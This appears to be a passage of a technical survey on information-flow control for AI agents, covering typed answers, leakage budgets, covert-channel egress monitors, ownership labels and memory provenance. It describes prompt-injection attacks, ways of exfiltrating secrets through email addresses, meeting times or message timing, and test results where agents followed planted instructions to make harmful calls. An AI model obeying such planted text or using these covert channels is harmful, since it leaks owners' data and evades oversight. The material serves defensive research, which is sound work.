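Constrained decoding can restrict the quarantined model's reply to "true" or "false". Telling the model to reply that way is not enough, because a planted instruction can tell it to write something else. A model produces text one token at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. With constrained decoding, the program that runs the model discards every token that would break the required format and picks from those that remain. If the format allows only "true" and "false", a planted instruction can still make the model return the wrong one, but it cannot make the model return any other text.

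Many services that run models already use constrained decoding to keep tool calls in a valid format. FIDES adds the type of the answer to its label. Costa and colleagues order types by how much information a value can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

An enumeration, or enum, is a choice from a fixed list, and a string is free text. A label is now a pair (ℓ, μ), where ℓ is the usual security label and μ is the type. The join combines each part separately. If the quarantined model reads an untrusted public web page, a yes-or-no answer gets the label ((untrusted, public), bool) and a summary gets ((untrusted, public), string). A policy can then allow the yes-or-no answer, but not the summary, to influence a call with consequences. Allowing the answer through in this way is an automatic form of endorsement, and the same method can declassify a small answer drawn from private data.

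With an enumeration, the planner can handle several kinds of email. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a quarantined model chooses whether to schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply or forward the email. An attacker who writes the email may be able to control that choice, so a developer should list only actions she would let a stranger trigger.

### Counting the bits

Quantitative information flow measures how much an output reveals about a secret. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes basing softer labels for model outputs on this measure. The measure also gives firm upper limits on how much a typed answer can reveal.

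Let *X* be the secret and *p*(*x*) the probability that an observer assigns to each possible value *x* before seeing an answer. The observer's uncertainty, in bits, is the entropy

*H*(*X*) = −Σₓ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

A four-digit PIN with 10,000 equally likely values has an entropy of log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. Let *Y* be the answer, and let *H*(*X* | *Y*) be the average uncertainty that remains once the observer has seen it. The Shannon leakage, also called mutual information, is the reduction:

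*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*)

An answer with *N* possible values can leak at most log₂ *N* bits, so a Boolean leaks at most 1 bit and a choice among eight options at most 3 bits.

Shannon leakage is an average, and an attacker may care more about the chance of guessing the secret. Before the answer, the best single guess is the most probable value, which is right with probability *V*(*X*) = maxₓ *p*(*x*). Let *p*(*x*, *y*) be the probability that the secret is *x* and the answer is *y*. After the answer, the chance of a correct guess is

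*V*(*X* | *Y*) = Σᵧ maxₓ *p*(*x*, *y*)

Min-entropy leakage is the increase in that chance, expressed in bits:

log₂ [*V*(*X* | *Y*) / *V*(*X*)]

The limit of log₂ *N* applies here too. Because *p*(*x*, *y*) is never larger than *p*(*x*), each of the *N* terms in the sum is at most *V*(*X*), so *V*(*X* | *Y*) is at most *N* times *V*(*X*). A Boolean can at most double the chance of a correct guess, and a choice among eight options can multiply it by at most eight.

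The two measures can disagree widely. Compare two tools that each answer one query about a random PIN:

| Answer | Possible answers | Shannon leakage | Min-entropy leakage | Chance of guessing the PIN afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder when the PIN is divided by 3 | 3 | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 0.03% |
| The whole PIN if it ends in 0, otherwise "no" | 1,001 | 1.47 bits | 9.97 bits | 10.01% |

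The second tool is slightly safer by Shannon leakage, but it reveals the entire PIN of one user in ten. Shannon leakage is an average, and it stays low here because the tool reveals almost nothing about the other nine users. Counting the tool's 1,001 possible answers gives log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits, which avoids this problem and makes it unnecessary to choose between the two measures.

### Fourteen questions for a PIN

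A Boolean limits what a single answer can reveal, but an attacker may be able to get several answers. The question "Is the PIN 5,000 or higher?" cuts 10,000 possibilities to 5,000, and each further question can halve what is left. Thirteen answers can distinguish at most 2¹³ = 8,192 PINs, but fourteen can distinguish up to 16,384, so fourteen well-chosen questions reveal any PIN. After ten, the attacker already has about a 10% chance of guessing it.

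In general, a series of answers with *N*₁, *N*₂, …, *N*ₖ possible values can turn out in at most *N*₁ × *N*₂ × … × *N*ₖ ways. The leakage from the whole series is therefore at most

log₂ *N*₁ + log₂ *N*₂ + … + log₂ *N*ₖ

This bound holds even if each question depends on the earlier answers. A policy engine can enforce a leakage budget by keeping a running total of bits for each secret and refusing any query that would exceed the budget. With a budget of 5 bits, an observer's chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN stays at or below 32 in 10,000, whatever the questions are.

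The type lattice cannot track this total because the join of bool and bool is bool, so the type in the context label is the same after fourteen yes-or-no answers as after one. A budget requires addition, so a developer would have to add a separate counter.

That counter has to cover everyone who could pool their answers, and it has to persist across conversations. Otherwise two people could ask seven questions each, or one person could ask seven today and seven tomorrow. It also has to count failed queries. If an observer can tell a failure from both "true" and "false", each query has three possible outcomes, and nine queries are enough to identify a four-digit PIN because 3⁹ is 19,683.

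The limit assumes the worst questions. Asking whether an email requests a meeting reveals next to nothing about a PIN that appears elsewhere in the mailbox. But an agent whose planner follows planted instructions may ask the questions an attacker wants. Requiring robust declassification would keep the system from answering such questions automatically.

### Typed answers that still carry too much

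A named type with a fixed format can still have an enormous number of values. In CaMeL, for example, the quarantined model can return an email address. If an attacker owns a domain and accepts mail for any name there, the part before the @ sign can encode data. Twenty lower-case letters and digits can carry about 103 bits, and a 16-digit card number needs only about 53. The result is still a valid address, so constrained decoding would allow it.

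Event details have the same weakness. A year contains 35,040 quarter-hour slots, so the start time of a meeting can carry about 15 bits, more than a PIN. Narrower types reduce the leak. If the user offers only half-hour slots between 9 and 5 on the next ten working days, the start time has 160 possible values and can carry about 7.3 bits. A recipient chosen from an address book of 200 people can carry about 7.6 bits, and the attacker's own address is not among the choices unless someone has added it.

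At the other extreme, even a one-bit answer can reveal too much. Suppose 1% of patients have a certain illness, and an agent reveals whether a particular patient has it. The Shannon leakage is only 0.08 bits, because an observer who guessed "no" would already be right 99% of the time. The min-entropy leakage is even smaller, about 0.015 bits. But if the patient does have the illness, the answer reveals the whole secret, and neither number reflects the harm to that person. The owner of such data therefore has to forbid the question rather than limit how many answers the agent gives.

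A single bit can also determine whether an agent makes a payment. If the agent pays an invoice whenever the quarantined model answers "true" to "Is this invoice genuine?", a forger only needs to change that answer.

### Secrets going out and influence coming in

The diagnosis and the invoice involve different risks. The agent would leak a secret by revealing the diagnosis even if the medical record contained no attacker's text, and it would pay the forger even if the invoice contained nothing private. The number of possible answers limits the flow in both cases, but releasing the diagnosis requires declassification, while acting on the invoice requires endorsement.

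The risk of leaking a secret depends on both the number of possible answers and the sensitivity of the question. When an attacker can influence the answer, the worst action it can trigger matters more than the number of possible answers. A choice among eight ways to file an email gives an attacker 3 bits of influence, yet it is much safer than one bit that releases a payment.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) uses typed answers to limit how untrusted text can influence an agent. L3M is Amazon researchers' software for running groups of agents, each with its own permissions. In the paper's example, an agent sorts bug reports that anyone can write. The agent runs a small program that gives a report to a new subagent with no files or network access, instead of reading the report itself. The subagent judges whether the report describes a regression in the parser, meaning a fault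 that an update introduced. The program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" and turns every other reply, failure or timeout into "unclear".

Only that word reaches the first agent, so a planted instruction has at most log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits of influence per call, assuming the call's timing reveals nothing more. Checking the reply in ordinary code gives the same limit as constrained decoding and also handles failures. As Eisenach and colleagues note, the check does not make the answer correct, and it is useless if the first agent also opens the report.

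### Limiting what a private agent can send

Eisenach and colleagues describe protecting secrets with two agents that communicate only by internal mail. The private agent can read a project's source code but has no network access. The researcher agent can search a few indexes of scientific papers but cannot read the project. The private agent might send the request "Find recent advances in adaptive gradient methods", and the researcher would reply with a summary of what it found.

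Let *S* be the private source code, *M* everything the private agent sends, *E* everything the researcher sends to the outside, and *Z* the public information both may draw on. The researcher can learn about *S* only through *M*. The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, says that processing a message cannot add information about where it came from. If every mail is padded so that *M* has a fixed length of *k* bytes, it follows that

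*I*(*S*; *E* | *Z*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *M* | *Z*) ≤ 8*k* bits

The researcher can make a thousand searches without raising this limit. Without the padding, the private agent could also signal through the length of its mail. The timing and number of messages, and any files the agents share, must either be part of *M* or be impossible to use.

A 64-byte mail has room for the 49-character request above. It can carry 512 bits, enough for two complete 256-bit encryption keys. Splitting the agents therefore keeps a large code base from leaking in bulk, but it doesn't protect a short secret.

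### L3M's account of what an agent has read

The current version of L3M does not enforce any limit on information. In an appendix, Eisenach and colleagues give a design for one, which they have not implemented. It would work like this:

1. Every piece of data has a label for its kind, such as payroll. Data from outside that no rule covers counts as non-public.
2. When an agent reads a file, receives a tool result or gets a message from another agent, L3M adds the size of the data to that agent's incoming total for its kind. The total never goes down.
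3. When the agent sends something, L3M adds the full size of the message to an outgoing total for every kind of data the agent has read.
4. A separate limit can stop the agent when a total gets too high.

L3M charges for data on arrival because that is the last point at which its kind is known, before the model mixes it with everything else. The data-processing inequality makes this workable. A secret can affect the agent's output only through the agent's state, meaning everything it has taken in, so the output cannot reveal more about payroll than entered that state. It also cannot reveal more than the agent sent. For each kind *K*:

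leak(*K*) ≤ min(incoming(*K*), outgoing(*K*))

Suppose an agent reads 64 bytes of non-public data and then sends two requests of 50 bytes each. It has leaked at most 64 bytes, the smaller of the total read (64) and the total sent (100). Taking the smaller number separately for each request would give 50 + 50 = 100, a needlessly high bound.

When one agent sends data to another, the receiver also takes on the sender's labels, so a secret still counts as leakage after passing through a chain of agents. L3M keeps a separate count of the non-public data in each stored file, tied to a hash of the file's contents. If someone replaces the contents, L3M counts the whole file as non-public when an agent next reads it.

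The limit is tight only if the agent reads little or sends little. If an agent reads a two-megabyte payroll file and writes long reports, both totals are large, and even the smaller one gives a loose limit. For this case, Eisenach and colleagues propose a menu. The private agent sends a short request, which counts against its total, and a public agent returns a list of *N* options. The private agent replies with the number of one option. That reply leaks at most log₂ *N* bits, or 8 bits for a list of 256, however much private data went into the decision. The public agent has to understand the options without further help, because any text derived from the secret would count at its full size.

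The inequality is a theorem, but applying it requires L3M to measure every route into and out of an agent. One unmeasured tool, shared file or timing signal would invalidate the limit. Eisenach and colleagues argue that this is manageable because data can enter L3M only through a fixed set of software components, each of which would count that data toward the totals. They have not measured leakage or how often useful work would run into the limits. The scheme also has a numerical form of label creep, because the totals never fall and a long-running agent would eventually reach any fixed limit.

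### A capacity ledger for outgoing messages

Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, accounts for leakage at the point where messages leave the agent. Metere assumes that an attacker controls what the agent sends and when, and knows how the defence works, but has not taken over the computer that runs the monitor. The attacker's messages go to approved destinations and look harmless, but they carry the secret in a covert channel, a feature that ordinary readers ignore, such as formatting, word choice or timing.

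The monitor inspects each outgoing message, rewrites features that could carry hidden data, and estimates how many hidden bits the message might still contain. It subtracts that estimate from the destination's own allowance, which refills at a fixed rate. When the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages to that destination.

Base64, for example, is a common way to write arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Each character can carry 6 bits, so a block of 100 characters counts as 600 bits against the allowance. This estimate is deliberately high, and a legitimate attachment in the same format would use just as much of the allowance.

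A refilling allowance limits the rate of leakage but not the total. If it refills at 10 bits a day, an attacker who starts with an empty allowance can extract a PIN in two days and a 256-bit key in 26. An attacker who can read messages at several approved destinations could use several allowances. L3M's totals never refill, so they do limit total leakage, but a company using them for months would need someone to grant more.

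The ledger also depends on the estimate. It works without identifying which secret a message contains, so it can limit leaks of data that passed through a model and lost its label. But the estimate for a short, ordinary sentence that states a diagnosis would probably be very low. Only a separate component of the monitor, which blocks recognised credentials and values that someone has marked as sensitive, could be expected to catch the sentence.

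Metere tested the monitor with programs that hide random bits in text messages and others that try to recover the bits after the monitor has processed the messages. The tests measured the mutual information between the hidden and recovered bits, which is zero when the recovered bits are no better than guesses. The monitor reduced the capacity of the text channels by an average of 60.2% with its default settings and by 100% when every component enforced its decisions.

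The gap exists because, by default, components that could damage legitimate messages only log what they find. Under those settings, four of the hiding methods got all their data through, although the monitor flagged every attempt. Full enforcement may rewrite a carefully formatted table, cancel a message containing a large block of code, or delay messages to disguise their timing.

These figures come from 20 trials per method and measure the whole monitor, so they don't show how much the ledger contributed. Metere works for Enclawed, the company behind the system. The 100% figure covers only the methods tested, and an attacker could invent another. Metere also acknowledges that no setting can stop a compromised agent from conveying one bit by sending or withholding a message.

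## An inbox with several owners: whose permission a release needs

Strict labels and leakage budgets both depend on someone who can grant exceptions. In most of the examples so far, that person was the agent's user. But much of anyone's inbox is other people's information, which the user may have no right to release.

### The same readers, a different owner

In Microsoft's example, Alex's agent has read Priya's email about the unreleased sales figures, with readers {Alex, Priya}, and Marco's email, with readers {Alex, Marco}. Only Alex may read both, so the agent can't send Marco a reply without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the result would be different:

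{Alex, Marco, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}

Now the agent can answer Marco without asking anyone. It still can't copy Priya on the answer, because she isn't a permitted reader of Marco's email.

These sets record who may read the data, but not who may change the set of readers. In the first case, the agent might ask Alex whether to send Marco the figures anyway. Those figures came from Priya, but the set would also be {Alex, Priya} if Alex had emailed Priya his own figures, which he could reasonably share. The agent can't tell from the label whose figures they are.

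### Labels with an owner for each restriction

*A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) proposed labels that keep this information. Its decentralized label model is designed for people who don't fully trust each other and have no central authority to decide what is secret. Each label has one or more parts, each with an owner and a list of readers. Priya's email would have the label {Priya: Alex, Priya}, which means Priya owns the restriction and lets Alex and herself read the text.

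When a program combines data from several owners, the result's label keeps each owner's list of permitted readers. Only people on every list, whom Myers and Liskov call the effective reader set, may read the result. An owner can loosen their own restriction by adding readers to their list or removing the list altogether, but can't change anyone else's.

The agent's reply to Marco would have this label:

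{Priya: Alex, Priya; Marco: Alex, Marco}

The effective reader set is {Alex}, as before. Alex owns neither part of the label, so his approval wouldn't change it. Sending the reply to Marco requires only Priya's consent, because Marco's part already allows him to read it. Copying Priya on the reply requires Marco's consent. In general, a release needs the consent of every owner whose list leaves out the recipient.

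### What one owner's consent changes

Suppose Alex has also written a sales forecast, and his agent writes a report that combines it with Priya's figures. The agent acts for Alex but not for Priya. Marco asks for a copy of the report.

| Data | Label | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's figures | {Priya: Alex, Priya} | Alex, Priya |
| Alex's forecast | {Alex: Alex, Priya} | Alex, Priya |
| The report | {Priya: Alex, Priya; Alex: Alex, Priya} | Alex, Priya |
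| The report after Alex adds Marco | {Priya: Alex, Priya; Alex: Alex, Marco, Priya} | Alex, Priya |
| The report after Priya adds Marco too | {Priya: Alex, Marco, Priya; Alex: Alex, Marco, Priya} | Alex, Marco, Priya |

Alex's consent changes the label but not who can read the report, so the agent can't send it until Priya agrees too. With a single merged list of readers, Alex's consent would have added Marco, and nothing would have shown that Priya hadn't agreed. Myers and Liskov kept each owner's list separate for this reason.

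Sometimes nobody can read a combined result until an owner removes its restrictions. Their later paper describes a taxpayer, Bob, who uses a tax program that relies on a secret database owned by the program's maker, Preparer. Bob's data is labeled {Bob: Bob}, and the database is labeled {Preparer: Preparer}. The finished tax form carries both parts, which have no reader in common. The program runs with Preparer's authority, so it can remove Preparer's part and let Bob read his form. It can't remove Bob's part, so it can't send his data anywhere else. The form reveals a little about the database, which Preparer can accept if its fee for each form is worth more than what Bob learns.

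### Acting for someone else

The model also needs a record of who can use whose authority. Myers and Liskov call people, groups and roles principals, and say that a principal *p* acts for another principal *q* if *p* has all of *q*'s powers. This means *p* can read anything *q* can read and loosen any restriction *q* owns. Every principal acts for itself, and if *p* acts for *q* and *q* acts for *r*, then *p* acts for *r*. To represent a group, an administrator records that each member acts for it. Every member can then read data whose label lists the group and loosen the group's restrictions.

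Myers and Liskov's *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (2000) gives an exact rule for comparing labels. A part *J* is at least as strict as a part *I* if two conditions hold:

- *J*'s owner acts for *I*'s owner.
- Everyone whom *J* allows to read is also allowed by *I*, counting anyone who acts for a listed reader.

Then *L*₁ ⊑ *L*₂ if, for every part of *L*₁, *L*₂ has a part at least as strict. A program that acts for certain principals may go further and replace *L*₁ with a looser label *L*₂ if

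*L*₁ ⊑ *L*₂ ⊔ *L*ₐ

where *L*ₐ contains one part for each of those principals, with an empty list of readers. For Alex's agent, *L*ₐ is {Alex: nobody}. An empty list is at least as strict as any list Alex has set, so his old restrictions always pass the test, whatever *L*₂ contains. Priya's part gets no such help. Alex doesn't act for her, so *L*₂ itself must contain a part that is at least as strict as hers. The agent can therefore add Marco to Alex's list but not to Priya's.

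The answer changes if Alex is Priya's manager and the company has recorded that managers act for their staff, as in one of Myers and Liskov's examples. Alex's empty list then covers Priya's part too, so his agent can release her figures without asking her. The company may want this when she is on leave, but it may not want every agent that works for a manager to have this power.

Myers and Liskov note that a system can separate the right to read for someone from the right to declassify for them. This seems a sensible default for agents. An agent could read whatever Alex can read but would need his approval before loosening a restriction he owns.

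Another way to limit an agent's authority is to give the power of release to a small program instead. In the 1997 paper's example of a bank, each customer owns the label on their requests, and the bank owns the record of its total assets. Updating the total after a withdrawal uses both the request and the record. A small component called the totaller acts for both the customer and the bank, so the customer doesn't need to trust the rest of the bank's software with the power of release. Priya could similarly authorise a short program to release her figures on the day of publication, so that Alex's agent would never need her authority.

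### Either owner, or both

Some information has two owners, either of whom can release it alone. For example, Alex and Priya might keep a project calendar together and agree that either of them may share it. To express this rule in Myers and Liskov's model, an administrator would have to create an extra principal for the pair and record who acts for it. The label format in *Disjunction Category Labels* (Stefan, Russo and colleagues, 2011) can express it directly.

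Each label has two halves, one for confidentiality and one for integrity. Each half is a logical formula of principals connected by "and" (∧) and "or" (∨). The calendar's confidentiality formula would be Alex ∨ Priya. A report containing both people's secrets would have Alex ∧ Priya. The join produces the same formula when a program combines data labelled Alex with data labelled Priya.

Data with the formula *S*₁ may flow to a place with the formula *S*₂ if *S*₂ logically implies *S*₁. If the program acts for some principals *P*, the condition becomes

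*P* ∧ *S*₂ ⟹ *S*₁

To send the calendar to Marco with Alex's authority, the agent checks whether Alex ∧ Marco implies Alex ∨ Priya. It does, so the agent can send the calendar. For the report, Alex ∧ Marco doesn't imply Alex ∧ Priya, so Priya has to consent too. The table shows whose consent is enough to send Marco each item. The third item is a contract that either Alex or Priya may share if the legal department agrees.

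| Item | Formula | Alex alone | Alex and Priya | Alex and Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Alex ∨ Priya | yes | yes | yes |
| Report | Alex ∧ Priya | no | yes | no |
| Contract | (Alex ∨ Priya) ∧ Legal | no | no | yes |

The owners don't have to consent at the same time. Priya can change the report's formula from Alex ∧ Priya to Alex, and Alex can release it a week later. Stefan and colleagues proved that splitting a release into steps like this never reduces the total authority it needs. But after Priya's step, Alex alone chooses the recipients. Under the decentralized label model, she could instead have added only Marco as a reader.

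This difference arises because the formulas don't separate reading from releasing. Documentation on Hackage, Haskell's package library, defines the confidentiality formula as the combinations of principals who may make the data public. If Priya lets Alex read her figures by labelling them Alex ∨ Priya, an agent with his authority can also publish them. The label {Priya: Alex, Priya} lets him read them but not publish them. A developer could get the same effect with formulas by creating a separate principal for Alex's screen and never giving the agent that principal's authority.

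### One subagent for each customer

Zhou and colleagues use these labels in ELBA, their system for agents that write Haskell programs, because the LIO library already supports them. In one example, a program fetches a page from phony.com. LIO adds that site to the integrity half of the program's current label, then stops the program when it tries to write to a place that accepts only the user's own data.

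The confidentiality half could enforce another rule they mention, that data from customer A must never reach customer B. An agent that reads both customers' files gets the formula A ∧ B, so it needs B's consent to write to A and A's consent to write to B. Zhou and colleagues suggest giving each customer a separate subagent that can access only that customer's data. The subagent for A keeps the formula A and can answer A without B's consent.

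Alex's agent could handle his inbox in the same way. A subagent that answers Marco without reading Priya's email can't reveal her figures, so nobody has to approve its reply. It might give a poor answer, though, because it wouldn't know that the figures exist or that Marco has to wait for them.

Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether an agent does useful work when two owners each control part of the data, so ELBA's results provide little evidence of how often joint ownership would delay ordinary work.

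### Posting to a Teams channel

Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel shows how an agent can check a whole group of recipients. In simplified form:

```
if the call comes from a trusted context: allow
missing = channel members − permitted readers of the text
if missing is empty: allow
otherwise: ask, listing the missing members
```

The policy engine gets the members from the Teams server when the agent tries to post. A final rule denies the call, apparently to cover cases where this lookup fails.

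In Microsoft's example, the message gives Friday as the day for announcing a new model. Two people may read the text, and the agent's context is untrusted. If the channel has five members, including those two, the agent asks for approval and warns that sending the message would declassify it to the other three. The sample warning identifies those three by 36-character user ID, so an application would have to turn the IDs into names before anyone could make a sensible decision.

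The request goes to the agent's user. The label lists the two people who may read the text, but not whether one of them or someone else owns it. If the message were based on Priya's figures, Alex's approval would still satisfy the policy.

If the label included owners, the policy engine could work out whom to ask by finding, for each missing member, the owners whose lists leave that person out. This would slow things down, because Priya may take a day to answer. The request could also leak information. If the agent asks Priya whether Marco may see her figures, it tells her that Marco has been asking, even though she isn't allowed to read his email.

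Priya may not be the right person to ask either. Quarterly sales figures probably belong to the finance department, even if she sent the email. The label could name Finance as the owner, and anyone who acts for Finance could approve the release. The company would have to keep the list of those people up to date.

The rule about trusted contexts doesn't depend on who owns the data. If colleagues' email counts as trusted, the agent can post Priya's figures to the whole channel, just as it could send them to Marco, even though she never agreed. In the decentralized label model, an agent acting only for Alex couldn't do this, even in a trusted context.

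Without the rule, Alex would get a request each time he deliberately shared his own work with someone new. A better rule might skip the request only when the context is trusted and Alex owns every restriction that the post would loosen. This would require labels with owners, which Microsoft's prototype doesn't have. Microsoft reports no test of the policy with several people's data.

### Members who join later

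When the agent posts, the policy checks who belongs to the channel. If new members can read old messages, someone who joins the next day sees the text without any check. Myers and Liskov had a similar concern about printers. A printer's label has to identify everyone who can pick up the paper, or the system will allow a leak.

A label could name the group instead of its members. If Priya lists "Sales team" as the reader, a new colleague can read her figures as soon as an administrator adds him to the group, and someone who leaves the group loses access. If she lists individuals, the agent would need approval before sending the figures to the new colleague, and the person who left would still be a permitted reader.

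Using the group's name is more convenient, but it gives whoever controls the membership a say in who can read Priya's data. Myers and Liskov say that changes to these records are extremely powerful and that a system must restrict them. They also assume that removals are rare, which may not be true of a busy Teams channel.

### Proof that an owner agreed

An agent also must verify that consent is real. Marco could write, "Priya says it's fine to send me the numbers," and the agent's model might treat this as her consent. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system called CXI that accepts approvals only from a record that outsiders can't write to. The word "approved" copied from an email, a log or another agent's message doesn't count.

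CXI also ties each permission to one exact action, including its recipient and content. An agent with permission to send Marco the quarterly total couldn't use that permission to send him each customer's figures. In 400 test runs, a coding agent completed 231 tasks safely, and Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised action. The tasks were in code repositories, so the result is evidence that the checking mechanism works, but not that it would work for consent among colleagues.

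### Labels between organisations

All of this assumes that the systems handling the data respect its labels. Myers and Liskov note that if the tax program runs on a computer that Bob controls, he can steal the database. Two companies whose agents exchange documents face the same problem, because each controls its own machines. Microsoft's format lets an agent attach labels to a message, but the receiving agent can ignore them. The sender should therefore treat the transfer as a release to everyone at the other company, unless it has reason to trust that company's software, such as a contract and an audit.

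The companies also have to agree on what the names in a label mean. A user ID from one company's directory is probably meaningless to the other's agent. The documentation on Hackage suggests user names, domain names or web addresses as names for principals, and a domain name would at least identify the company.

One company also shouldn't have to accept the other's claims about who will read something. Under Myers and Liskov's rules, a principal accepts someone's description of who can read an output channel only if that person acts for the principal. If a supplier says that only its lawyers can open a shared folder, the customer's agent shouldn't rely on this unless the customer has authorized the supplier to act for it.

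Data can also lose its label when it leaves a system and comes back. Suppose a company restricts a draft contract to its legal team, its agent sends the draft to a supplier's agent for comment, and the supplier's agent replies with a summary. If the company's system labels all mail from the supplier as readable by any employee, the whole staff can read the contract's terms, though nobody at either company approved that release. Myers and Liskov warn that two computers can launder labels in this way if their administrators choose the labels on incoming and outgoing channels carelessly.

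The company could prevent this by giving everything from the supplier a label at least as strict as the draft's. But then only the legal team could read the supplier's price list.

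## MemLineage and SPA: keeping labels on what an agent remembers

Data can lose its label without leaving the company. An assistant that works for people over several weeks saves summaries, notes and answers to reuse, and each is a new copy that needs its own label.

Suppose a company lets only Alex and Priya read a planning document, which contains the sentence "The Leeds office will close in March." The company's assistant serves all staff and has one shared memory. On Monday, Alex asks it to summarise the document. The table shows what happens to that sentence if the assistant has no flow control.

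| Copy | What the system stores | How the label gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Document | the text, with readers {Alex, Priya} | it is still there |
| Summary | new text from the model | nothing links the new text to the document's readers |
| Memory entry | the summary, its date and its author, the assistant | any context label disappears when the conversation ends |
| Retrieval index | fragments of the summary, each with an embedding | the indexing program copies the text without its permissions |
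| Cache | a question and the finished answer | the program finds answers by the question alone |

A week later, Marco asks the assistant where his team could meet in April. The assistant searches its index, finds the summary and tells him that Leeds will have closed by then. Marco couldn't have opened the document himself, but the stored summary doesn't record that.

Some systems prevent one of these losses. Copilot gives a new file the label of the document it came from, and NeuroTaint saves source labels beside stored text but uses them only to audit finished runs. A system has to keep the label on every copy to protect the sentence.

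### MemLineage's record of ancestors

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes an agent memory in which each entry records what it came from. This is meant to stop an attacker's text from triggering an action long after the agent first read it. In the paper's hardest case, the agent summarises an attacker's web page and saves the summary. Weeks later, the agent retrieves the summary while handling an unrelated request, and the summary leads it to send an email or run code. Checking who wrote the memory entry doesn't prevent this, because the agent wrote the summary itself.

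They say FIDES would miss this attack because its labels last only for one run. The context label does last only for one run, but tools in Costa and colleagues' design also label the data they write, so a memory tool built that way would keep the label.

Each MemLineage entry contains:

- the text, the time and the author, which may be the user, the agent, a tool or an outside source;
- hashes (short fingerprints) of the original data and of the model's prompt when it wrote the entry;
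- a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external);
- the entry's parents, meaning the memories in the model's context at the time, each with a weight between 0 and 1 for its estimated influence;
- the author's digital signature.

A new entry *c* takes the worst trust level among the parents *p* whose weight *w* exceeds a threshold τ:

trust(*c*) = max { trust(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ }

The simplest way to set the weights is to give 1 to everything the agent had just retrieved, which amounts to the conservative join. A second language model can instead score each parent's influence. Ouyang and Hou also propose using attention inside the agent's own model, but have not tested this.

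The signature covers every other field, including the trust level and the list of parents, so editing a stored label invalidates the signature. An append-only log lets an auditor confirm that an entry belongs to the memory's history. These protections assume that the attacker has neither the signing keys nor control of the computer. They also can't show that a label was correct when the author signed it.

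When the agent retrieves a memory, MemLineage checks the signature and the log, and discards the memory if either check fails. It puts the remaining memories into the prompt between markers that give their trust levels. Before a sensitive call, such as a payment, ordinary code reads the markers on the memories that the call's arguments mention, and can block the call if any of them is untrusted. This check might therefore miss a memory that influenced only the choice of tool.

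A policy can also specify which sources may supply a particular argument. For example, it can allow the recipient of a payment to come from a trusted bill but not from an outsider's to-do list. If the model takes the recipient from the list, MemLineage can replace it with the one on the bill and retry the call.

### Losing an ancestor

If no parent's weight exceeds τ, MemLineage labels the entry trusted. Ouyang and Hou call this default conservative because it doesn't invent an untrusted ancestor, but acknowledge it is also the most permissive choice for the check on actions.

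In one of their tests, the scoring model's estimate falls by 30% with each successive summary, giving weights of 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With τ at 0.3, the untrusted label survives four summaries and disappears at the fifth. With a higher threshold, it would disappear sooner.

An agent can also save a note without recording a parent. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on such notes, but it also blocks a reminder the user saved directly, unless she confirms it.

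MemLineage doesn't address confidentiality. It would let the assistant tell Marco about Leeds, because the planning document is trustworthy and answering a question isn't a sensitive action. The parent records could also support confidentiality if each summary took the intersection of its parents' reader lists. That intersection would have to include even parents with low weights, because ignoring one would declassify its contents based on an estimate.

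### Scripted attacks and a few live ones

Ouyang and Hou used scripts instead of a language model for both the attacker and the agent in their main tests. The table shows which attacks succeeded.

| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry from an author without a registered key | succeeds | blocked | blocked |
| Poisoned entry saved under the agent's own signature | succeeds | succeeds | blocked |
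| Attacker's text summarised by the agent | succeeds | succeeds | blocked |

Each result in the table is the fixed outcome of a script, so the results confirm that the mechanism works as designed but don't measure how often a real attack would succeed. MemLineage also gave every retrieved parent a weight of 1, so these tests provide no evidence about the scoring model.

The researchers then had real models summarise an outside document into memory and recall it in a second session. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex made the harmful call in 5 of 20 trials (25%) and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10 (20%). Neither model made it with MemLineage, but the samples are so small that the true rates could be as high as 16% and 28%, respectively. GPT-5.2 never made the call, even without a defence.

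An agent set up to trust instructions in tool results was tested on six combinations of a banking task and an attack from AgentDojo. It followed all six attacks without MemLineage and none with it. AgentDojo has no memory that lasts between sessions, so the test covered only the check before an action. When MemLineage replaced an attacker's payment details, it took the correct ones from the benchmark's answers. A real deployment would need a trusted source for them, such as the bank's invoice records.

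### SPA plans from descriptions of stored data

The system in *SPA* never shows stored text to the model that plans. Its example covers two days:

1. On Monday, the user asks the agent to fetch an invoice from Acme and keep the details. An attacker has put a false account number in the invoice. SPA saves the details, their untrusted label and a short description of what they are.
2. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed yesterday. The planner receives her request and the description, but nothing from the invoice itself. It writes a complete plan to retrieve the details and pass them to the payment tool.
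3. Before any tool runs, SPA checks the plan. The retrieved details get their stored label back. If the payment tool requires trusted arguments, SPA rejects the whole plan.

When SPA rejects a plan, it doesn't send the planner the reason or request another plan, because the planner could then keep revising an unsafe plan until it passed.

Plans use a small language with six kinds of step: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, querying a quarantined model, displaying something, choosing between branches and repeating steps. A result's label is the join of its inputs' labels and the labels of any conditions that determined whether the step ran. SPA checks both branches of a condition, and a variable created inside a branch can't be used outside it, which rules out Fenton's trick.

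The labels cover confidentiality as well as integrity. If the Leeds summary had a confidential label, SPA would reject a later plan to post it publicly. If a plan only displayed the summary somewhere that doesn't allow confidential data, SPA would run the plan but replace the summary with a redaction mark.

Checking everything in advance means that the label on a tool's result can depend on the tool and its arguments, but not on what the tool returns. If the same search can find both the Leeds plan and the lunch menu, an administrator has to give all its results the stricter label or risk exposing the plan.

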